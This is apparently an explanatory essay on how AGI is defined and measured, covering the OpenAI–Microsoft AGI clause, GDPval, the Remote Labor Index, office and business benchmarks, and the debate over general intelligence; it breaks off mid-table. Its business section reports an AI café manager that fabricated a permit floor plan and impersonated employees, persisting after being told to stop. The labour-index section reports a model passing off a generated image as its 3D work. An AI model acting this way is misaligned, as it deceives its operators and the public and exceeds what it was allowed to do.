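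Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays popularized a related standard, the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could hire for almost any job done remotely, including scientific research. This standard is easier to meet than OpenAI's in that it doesn't require physical work. But "almost any" is a larger share than OpenAI's "most", and "drop-in" implies that the company shouldn't have to reorganize itself around the AI. Todd's own version also requires that the AI do most economically important remote tasks for no more than a skilled person would cost, leaving aside tasks that people value because a human does them, such as some kinds of art.

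### The profit threshold in the Microsoft agreement

For several years a definition of AGI also had legal force. Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 in return for commercial rights to its technology, and those rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies had to agree on what AGI was. Their 2019 contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

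A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a profit threshold for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the work-based definition. The sum seems to have come from the investors' expected returns rather than from any theory of intelligence. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of about $13 billion.

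Profit is a poor measure of generality. A company could earn $100 billion from an AI that only writes software, while competition could keep the price of a fully general system so low that its owner never earned that much.

The clause no longer has any force, so if OpenAI declares AGI now, neither Microsoft's license nor OpenAI's payments to it change. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and in February 2026 they said the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. It keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to it continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison concluded from this phrase that the clause was dead, and The Decoder's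 *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone.

### Doing a task, doing a job and replacing a worker

Claims that AI can "do the work" of some profession often fail to distinguish between doing a task, doing the whole job, and replacing the worker. For an account manager at a company that makes medical equipment, preparing a price quote from a customer's request and a price list is a task. The job also includes finding customers, noticing when a request makes no sense, negotiating, and remembering what each customer complained about last year. To replace the account manager, an AI has to do the whole job at a cost the company will accept, including the cost of checking its work and fixing its mistakes.

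An AI can save money on tasks long before it can replace anyone. Suppose a company lets an AI try each task first and pays a professional to do it again whenever the AI fails. If c is the cost of the AI's attempt, k the cost of checking it, h the professional's price and p the AI's chance of success, the average cost per task is

c + k + (1 − p) × h

This is less than h whenever p is greater than (c + k) / h. If an attempt costs $20, checking costs $80 and the professional charges $500, trying the AI first saves money if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. The company still needs the professional for the failures, and somebody must be able to tell which attempts failed.

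### GDPval and well-specified tasks

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests AI systems on single tasks with clear instructions. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues chose 44 occupations, mostly done on computers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. They hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. For the 220 tasks in the public set, other experts from the same occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour.

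The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Wiblin puts the share of outright wins at about 40%. The models lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions, though GPT-5's main weakness was formatting. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

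Wiblin reports that the probability of a grader preferring the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's is now under 5%. The graders behind this figure are AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI, runs its own version of GDPval in which a panel of leading models compares pieces of work and the results become Elo ratings, as in chess. It set the human professionals at 1000, and in June Fable 5 scored 1818. On the standard Elo formula, the chance that the judges prefer the human's work is

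1 / (1 + 10^(818/400))

or a little under 1%.

AI graders are less reliable than this precision suggests. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Even with an average gap of only five points, the grader could consistently prefer the style of recent models. Wiblin still considers the improvement real, because AI graders had preferred the human work less than a year earlier. Human graders had also put AI well ahead by February, so the remaining doubt is about the size of its lead.

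The newest results no longer include a comparison with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which has results up to late November, fixes its scale to a DeepSeek model instead. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and models from two other companies are within 10 points of it. The margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the test no longer clearly separates the very best models. Fable 5.2 is a little further behind, at 1830.

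GDPval's tasks are also more clearly specified than most work. The instructions contain everything the AI needs, and it has one attempt with no chance to ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. They also found that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs. They expect AI to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time delegating and checking them.

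### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought past work from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork and kept 240 projects, including product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and web apps. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the projects took an average of 28.9 hours and had an average price of $632.60, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. The AI receives the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's.

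| Date | Model | Share of projects at professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which also gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. In just over a year, the best score has risen from the equivalent of 6 to 99 out of 240 projects. Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on GDPval, but Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects.

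Better harnesses account for some of the rise. The first models had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized each draft. The extra time and software evidently weren't enough alone, because Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored below 4%. In July, all three new models had the full setup, yet Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8.

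The July results also cast doubt on AI graders. The researchers built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would, and they adjusted it until it agreed with the human evaluators on older models. But it then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom instead of a view of its crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in 3D software and examine it, which current AI does badly. GDPval's judges mostly deal with documents and spreadsheets, so they may overstate scores less. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

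On the Remote Labor Index, a model's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer, because current models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some long ones in minutes. METR's time horizons depend on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. Since that assumption doesn't hold for these projects, a forecaster can't get a date for AI doing remote work in general by extending METR's graph to one-month or one-year tasks.

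The researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and a freelancer charged about $633 on average. By the break-even formula, a client trying the AI first would need it to succeed on about 24% of projects, before paying for any checking. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%. If Fable 5.2 costs the same and succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, its 41.3% success rate would save about $111 per project, minus the cost of checking. On a project at the median price of $200, however, it would have to succeed 75% of the time to break even. These estimates are cautious because most attempts cost less than the limit.

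Even so, freelance projects are more clearly defined than ordinary employment. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out work that involves talking to the client or takes months to evaluate. It also leans toward work that evaluators can look at or listen to. But freelancers often do start with only a brief and some files, so the index's format is closer to the real job than GDPval's is.

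### Office projects with thousands of files

An employee has to find the relevant facts in old emails and half-finished documents, some of which are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test that recreates this problem. Experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey built four projects of several weeks each, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The projects contain 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. AI judges check each piece of work against a list of requirements and compare its analysis and presentation with those of another model's work.

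In June 2026, Fable 5 led the test but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Strict marking doesn't explain most of the failures, because the stronger models together passed only about 55% of the checks that needed nothing beyond the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed information from five or more files. The standard is still very strict. A model that passed 90% of checks would complete only about 3% of tasks perfectly if each task had 33 independent checks. Many human consultants would miss something too, but the test doesn't measure people, so nobody knows how they would score.

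AA-Briefcase also leaves out part of what makes long projects difficult. Models do each task in a separate run, without their earlier work, so the test can't show whether a model would correct a mistake it made in week one.

Results from the autumn suggest that professional work with many files remained hard. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files and expects them to find problems the client has overlooked. To pass, an attempt must score at least 95% on the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing 10.8% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score of any model on a test of reading long professional documents, meeting every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. Surge AI created both tests. It sells data to AI companies and has a commercial interest in finding things that models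 can't do, which affects which tasks it chooses, but the models still failed them.

### Running a business

An AI managing a business has to set its own priorities, and it may not learn for months whether a decision was right. Such slow and ambiguous results also make it hard to train an AI for this work.

In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, and its score is the money it has at the end. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that models were finishing with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The benchmark's creators estimate that a good human player could make over $60,000. Wiblin doubts that the gap matters much, because the best strategy is a peculiar one in which the player persuades suppliers to provide stock almost for free, then sells only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Some newer models also earned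 less because their training had made them less willing to use ruthless tactics. Still, he thinks a sensible person would stop to work out how the game rewards players, which the models mostly failed to do.

In the AI Village, which Wiblin also describes, groups of models work on real projects. They have raised $2,000 for charity and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. They lose track of what they are doing less often than older models did, but they spend too much time planning and too little carrying out their plans.

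Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has also put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager, an AI agent called Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and usually ordered enough food. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol license. When told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. In about two months, the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries while its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000, which implies it spent roughly $26,000.

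Luna, an agent based on Claude, manages the San Francisco shop. It handles daily operations fairly well, but it bought too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras on sale. It does almost no long-term strategic planning. The shop's balance dropped from $94,000 to $64,000 in its first three months, mostly because of rent.

Two businesses are too few to give a success rate, and nobody ran a matching café with a human manager. Most new cafés eventually fail, and a person might have lost as much money on the same premises. Mona's conduct over the licenses is stronger evidence than the bank balance, because an employer would probably dismiss a human manager for it. Wiblin says models have gone "from catastrophic failure to mere failure" at this sort of work. He doesn't think anyone can yet tell whether they are improving faster at tidy or untidy tasks, because there is no common scale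 for comparing them. Both businesses also opened before the models of autumn 2026, so their record probably no longer shows what the best AI can do.

### Whether paid work is a fair test of generality

Critics object that economic tests confuse what an AI can do with whether anyone uses it. An AI that can do a job may go unused because a law reserves the job for people or because managers are slow to change how they work. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they designed GDPval to measure ability before adoption. The objection is a good reason to reject tests based on profits or unemployment. It applies little to GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because their graders judge the work itself.

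Price is harder to separate from ability. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) discusses the rise in the Remote Labor Index as a contest between AI's growing abilities and people's comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if, by doing it, they give up less value in other work than a rival would. If computing power is scarce, companies may reserve it for the most profitable tasks and leave the rest to people, even if AI could do those better too. Scarcity is already a factor. Wiblin reports that the rent for an AI chip first sold in 2022 rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. People may therefore keep jobs in fields that AI has mastered because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

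The LEAP panel's job-based threshold for AGI includes a cost limit, so the date it is met could slip because systems are too expensive. It seems better to report capability and cost separately, as the Remote Labor Index does with its success rate and cost savings, so that readers can decide what price is reasonable. On AA-Briefcase, for example, Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task and the cheapest model about four cents, but the cheap models did much worse.

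A more damaging objection is that a system could do most paid work without being general. In an economy with 1,000 kinds of task, the 200 most common might take up 80% of working hours. An AI trained heavily on those 200 could meet OpenAI's definition even if it failed at the other 800 and at anything new. By François Chollet's standard, its skill would be little evidence of intelligence because it came from extensive practice.

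The argument for judging generality by work is that paid work reflects the variety people face better than puzzles do. Puzzle designers have to imagine what might be difficult, whereas freelance clients wanted a ring redesigned or a song rearranged and weren't trying to test AI. Such a project can require a model to interpret a vague brief, use unfamiliar software, judge how something looks and keep a dozen files consistent. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter, about 21% on the Remote Labor Index and 4.8% on the tax assignments. These scores don't share a scale, but anyone judging the model's versatility by ARC-AGI-3's games alone would have greatly overestimated how well it would do at work.

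This reply is convincing when a model fails, but less so when it succeeds. A model may complete a project because it can cope with unfamiliar work or because its developer trained it on thousands of similar projects, and the result looks the same either way. Paid work also omits much of what adults must manage. Todd's examples of tasks at which AI was worse than almost everyone included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, which most people do without pay. The drop-in remote worker is a better standard of generality than "most economically valuable work" because a company can give a new employee a job that didn't exist a year ago, and no developer can have trained the AI for it in advance.

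## What a scaled-down general intelligence could be

People who expect AGI soon often add that the first version will be minimal, weak, early or incomplete. Those words can describe three different systems. A weak general intelligence would do everything a person can do, but somewhat worse. An incomplete one would match people at most tasks but be unable to do others. An uneven one would be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. A prediction of limited AGI by 2027 could be true of one of these systems but not the other two.

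### Three systems with the same average

On the ten-domain score that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, all three kinds of system could get the same total. Suppose each averages 90%.

| System | Scores in the ten domains | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% in all ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Incomplete | 100% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Uneven | 100% in eight, 50% in two | 90% | 87% | 50% |

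The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a system that scores zero on one ability gets 0% overall, no matter how good it is at the rest. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* criticizes the ordinary average for letting high scores elsewhere make up for a missing ability.

The geometric mean has the opposite fault of reacting too strongly to one very low score. GPT-5 averaged 57%, but its zero for storing long-term memories gives it a geometric mean of 0%, the same as the much less capable GPT-4. Raising its memory score from 0% to 1%, a difference too small for any grader to measure, would lift its geometric mean to 39% and its ordinary average by a tenth of a point. The geometric mean also barely separates the uneven system from the weak one, and neither average reflects superhuman ability because each domain score is capped at 100%. The lowest score separates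 the three systems best, but it can't replace the whole profile.

The weak system could attempt any desk job, and its employer would mostly worry about mistakes. Suppose a score of 90% meant getting nine steps in ten right, though a test score isn't a success rate. The system would then finish a ten-step task without an error 35% of the time, and a twenty-step task 12% of the time. It could draft letters or tutor students if somebody caught the errors. It would be a bad choice for dispensing medicines, where a mistake can do harm before anyone notices.

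The jobs the incomplete system would fail at depend on what it lacks. Without hearing, it couldn't interpret at a meeting or answer a help line, but it could still draft patents. Without long-term memory, it could read an X-ray or translate a contract, but it couldn't follow a patient for a year or get to know the pupils in a class it taught. A lack of memory probably rules out more jobs than a lack of hearing, because nearly every employee has to learn on the job. Extra checking helps the weak system but does little for this one, because it would still lack the same ability on the second attempt.

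If the uneven system's low scores were in vision and memory, it might excel at mathematics but be unreliable at architecture. It would do best in a team where people made up for its weaknesses. Its manager would have trouble predicting its failures, because a person who excels at geometry can normally read a simple diagram, but this system might not.

### Legg's minimal and full AGI

In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A lower bar would include systems that fail at things we expect anyone to do, while a much higher one would exclude many people. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony.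 Legg separates the two because knowing how to build a machine with typical human abilities doesn't mean knowing how to build one with a genius's abilities.

Minimal AGI is weaker than full AGI, but it must still be able to do every cognitive task that people can typically do. To test a system, Legg would first give it a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which he knows typical human performance. Failing any of them would disqualify it. If it passed them all, a team would spend a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team could examine the system's inner workings. If the team found no such task, Legg would accept that the system had reached minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

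Minimal AGI could still be uneven, because the definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Legg expects AI to reach professional level or beyond in coding and mathematics before its weakest abilities match those of ordinary people. On his account, the first minimal AGI would be superhuman at its best tasks and about as good as a typical person at its worst.

Legg's test is harder to pass than the word "minimal" implies. The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to definitions that require an AI to do anything any human can do on a computer, because very few people could meet them. Legg's test is less demanding because it requires only typical human abilities, but an AI must have all of them, and few people do.

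In December 2025, Legg thought AI was still some way from passing. Models could speak some 150 languages and knew facts about the small New Zealand town where he grew up. But they were poor at learning skills over a long period, the way a new employee does, and at reasoning about pictures. For example, they had trouble counting the lines that meet at one point in a network diagram, and judging which of two cars was larger when one was farther away. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these weaknesses, but expected many others.

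Legg gives a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, a forecast he has held since at least 2009. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which would mean 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. In October 2026 his fellow founder Demis Hassabis gave an earlier date, late 2029 at the latest, for a threshold closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI. The two spoke ten months apart, so recent progress may explain some of the difference.

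### "Early" AGI and "weakly general" AI

Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI", according to Scientific American, and described it as an early and still incomplete version of AGI. "Early" suggests a weak system that will improve at everything, while "incomplete" suggests that parts are missing. Both words fit GPT-4's results on the ten-domain score, where it got zero in four domains and scored above 60% only in general knowledge.

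Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has one question with a lower threshold, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and another with a higher threshold, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus). Each requires a single unified system to meet four conditions.

| Type of test | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
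| Conversation | pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner silver prize | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Common sense or knowledge | score 90% on sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve | score at least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90% on average |
| Mathematics or coding | beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
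| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies another forecasting site's higher threshold and adds that at least some people must be able to meet all the conditions.

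The "weakly general" question covers four skills, so a system could pass while lacking many other abilities. Such a system could be incomplete, uneven or both, so "weakly general" doesn't mean the same as weak in the sense used above. The exam condition for "general" AI is stricter because it sets a minimum score as well as an average. If the same rule applied to the ten domains, the weak system with 90% throughout would pass, but the incomplete and uneven systems would fail despite having the same average.

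The higher threshold is a poor guide to when AI will match people at cognitive work because it requires assembling a model car. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis of AGI forecasting questions, identifies robotics as the probable limiting factor and calls this question only a rough proxy for AGI. An AI that could do every purely intellectual task might still fail to assemble the car. Even meeting all four conditions might not make an AI independent enough to replace remote workers.

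Forecasters have moved the two dates by very different amounts.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general" AI | Median for "general" AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

The gap between the medians shrank from more than five and a half years to just over three. The lower threshold's date may have stayed the same because so much now depends on one old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, considered the other three conditions met by February. He credited each to a different OpenAI model, though the question requires one system to meet them all. GPT-6 Astra has since learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people, so the *Montezuma's Revenge*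 condition may now be achievable. But ARC's games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps. Somebody also still has to run the test and publish the result.

The median forecast on another Metaculus question is 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence. Counting from September 2027, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the median date for "general" AI in the same set of forecasts. Different people answered the two questions, and adding medians is imprecise. Still, it makes sense for superintelligence to come first if forecasters expect AI to find building a model car harder than outthinking people.

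### General first, capable later

The language models of 2023 are the best historical support for the idea of a weak general intelligence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that these models were already general and would become more capable. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for many kinds of calculation, which later computers did far better.

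The essay describes five ways the models were general. They covered any topic that people had written about online, did many kinds of task, handled images and sometimes sound as well as text, used dozens of languages, and could take on a new task from instructions alone. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasize the last of these. For example, a user could make up the word "equiantonyms", define it as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for examples. A narrow system can do only the tasks its engineers had in mind, even if there are several.

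Agüera y Arcas thinks mastering language gives a model much broader abilities. Musser points out that this doesn't hold for people, who may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music after brain damage has left them unable to speak or understand words. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models differ because nothing in them cleanly separates language from reasoning.

Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, called the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". The complaint has some merit, because the essay limits its claim to tasks that people can pose and answer in words, with measurable results. That excludes tasks such as reading body language or keeping a team motivated for a year. The models were general within a large class of tasks that suited them.

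The comparison with ENIAC also fails when a system lacks an ability. A slow computer with enough time and storage can do any calculation that a fast one can. But more time wouldn't have enabled GPT-4 to remember a conversation from the previous week, because it had no way to store one. Legg similarly says that continual learning may need new components, such as a store of recent experiences that the developer later trains into the model.

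GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains, roughly as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would have expected, but its score for storing memories stayed at zero. So early language models were weak in some abilities and lacked others, and general improvement strengthened the weak abilities faster than it added the missing ones.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Some researchers reject the idea of a scaled-down general intelligence because they think general intelligence does not exist. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children's minds change easily, which helps them learn quickly but makes them bad at long-term planning. If such conflicts are unavoidable, no single mind can be excellent at everything.

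Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, develop the objection at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and recognizing objects, and that people mistake these skills for generality because they can't perceive what they lack. Magnus Carlsen, by many accounts the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are no longer hard to write. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. People also can't learn to navigate by echoes as well as bats do.

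LeCun had made the same case more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that interview and Hassabis's public reply, which Elon Musk endorsed. Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success at every possible task. He agreed that any finite system must specialize somewhat, but argued that the brain's basic design could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He thought it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

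Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is correct, but nearly all the problems people can't handle are useless. Consider rules that take ten yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 1,024 combinations of facts, and so 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Almost none of these rules has a pattern, so the only way to learn a typical one is to memorize 1,024 arbitrary answers. People lose nothing by being unable to master most of them. Hassabis could therefore be right that people can learn a very wide range of worthwhile things, even though they can learn almost none of what is mathematically possible.

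The same reply also weakens their argument from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all the others when averaged over every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that true generality isn't feasible and that specialists will win, so people should use one AI for protein research and a different one for the laundry. But the theorem still allows one system to be excellent at all the tasks people care about, because those tasks share a lot of structure.

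How much a system gains by specializing is therefore a practical question. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded with a design made for that one task. In mathematics and programming, however, general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra are among the best systems. Goldfeder and colleagues can answer that such models may specialize internally, since some send different queries to different parts of the network. But a customer with one system that does many things well has little reason to care how its parts divide the work. Separate parts for learning and planning might also resolve the conflict Gopnik describes between the two.

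The objection works better against the idea that human ability is the upper limit. A system with full marks in all ten domains would have the main human abilities but lack many that a machine could have. But Goldfeder and colleagues also define their alternative goal by comparison with people. Superhuman adaptable intelligence is a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. So it still makes sense to ask whether a system covers all of the human range, some of it, or all of it badly. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks, much as François Chollet does, though they reject his use of people as the benchmark. They also leave open which tasks count as useful.

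### Whether the term AGI is still useful

Even if the human range is a sensible standard, an uneven system reaches different parts of it at different times. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks this has made the term AGI nearly useless. She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away. When all AI was narrow, people could talk about AGI without agreeing on what it was, because every version lay in the same direction. If AI had improved evenly, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, the best systems are now inside the cloud, satisfying some definitions and falling well short of others.

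Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. He now thinks they still need to learn from experience and produce real breakthroughs. The forum post *AGI is Here* took the opposite view in February 2026, calling Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 "minimum viable AGI" because they could reason, plan, pursue goals and attempt most tasks. It conceded that they lacked continual learning, full perception and robot bodies, which many people regard as part of AGI. One reader replied that "general" loses its contrast with "narrow" if the term allows exceptions.

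Toner would replace the term "AGI" with specific milestones, chosen for their consequences. Fully automated AI research might greatly speed up progress, and AI as adaptable as people might cause permanent mass unemployment. AI that could supply its own energy and chips would no longer depend on people. To make the separate point that AI can still improve a lot, she suggests "superintelligence", which is also vague but still far enough away to indicate a direction.

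Todd agrees that it would be ideal to replace "AGI" with more precise terms, but he defends the human level as "a natural spot to draw the line". An AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive. One that can do almost everything a person can do could act independently, which would be more like adding workers to the economy, or even a new species. He worries that calling today's systems AGI would make people complacent, because they may see life going on as usual and conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

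A simple calculation supports Todd's line. If AI does 95% of a project instantly and people do the other 5% at their usual speed, the project goes at most 20 times faster. At 99%, the limit is 100 times. People stop limiting the pace only when AI can do the last 1% as well. An incomplete system can therefore be enormously useful and still have a very different effect from a complete one, a difference people obscure when they call both "AGI".

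The human level is less definite than this suggests. The neuroscientist Gary Lupyan points out that today's schoolchildren routinely learn mathematics that was beyond people a few hundred years ago. Anyone's ability also depends on whether they have a pencil, a calculator or a week to think. Todd accepts that AI could transform society without reaching the human level at every task, for example by being superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs. His threshold is the point at which people are no longer needed for cognitive work, but an uneven system could have its largest effects years earlier.

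## The argument that near-term systems will lack versatility

The usual argument that the AI systems of 2027 will fall short of human versatility has four premises:

1. AI companies will train the systems of 2027 much as they train today's.
2. That training mainly improves skills that a computer can check automatically.
3. Human versatility also needs abilities that the training leaves weak.
4. Those weaknesses will last beyond the end of 2027.

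The argument depends on all four premises, so small doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each premise an independent 80% chance of being true should give only about a 41% chance to all four being true. If one is false, near-term systems could still lack versatility for some other reason, but this argument wouldn't show that they do.

The November 2025 forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* makes a blunt version of this argument. It lists six problems that researchers must solve before AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them. Wiblin, who takes the possibility of AGI in the next few years seriously, considers a milder version the best case against it. In this version, models excel at structured tasks because companies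 can give them fast feedback, but most real jobs are much messier.

### Whether training will change before the end of 2027

Companies train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Useful agents appeared in late 2025, and Wiblin knows of no better explanation than that companies did more of both kinds of training. He thinks the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, also came from scale, because Anthropic seems to have trained a new, much larger model from scratch. The model is rumored to be five times the size of the previous generation.

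About thirteen months remain before the end of 2027. A new training method would have to work in small experiments, then at full scale, and then in a product. Several groups are working on quite different methods, but these are still at the stage of startups and academic papers.

A faster change happened recently. The first reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. Wiblin reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index then became two to three times as fast. So a new method can change the trend as soon as it reaches a product, and one that is unknown outside a company today could matter in 2027. The premise is likely to hold for most of that year, unless AI itself greatly shortens the research.

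### How training on checkable rewards works

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards needs tasks whose results a program can grade. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes one such training run in detail. The run used Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model that already programs well, and 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these tasks, the model receives a real software project and a request for a change, such as a new feature with a dozen stated requirements.

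The model attempts each task eight times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. It has no access to a correct solution or to the tests that will grade the new feature, so it can't write code just to satisfy those tests. After each attempt, a program runs those tests and a second set that checks that everything that used to work still does. The reward is the fraction of the new feature's tests that the attempt passes, or zero if the attempt breaks anything that worked before.

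The training program then compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

This example uses four attempts instead of eight, and a task with 12 new checks.

| Attempt | New checks passed | Old tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 12 | all pass | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| B | 6 of 12 | all pass | 0.50 | +0.45 |
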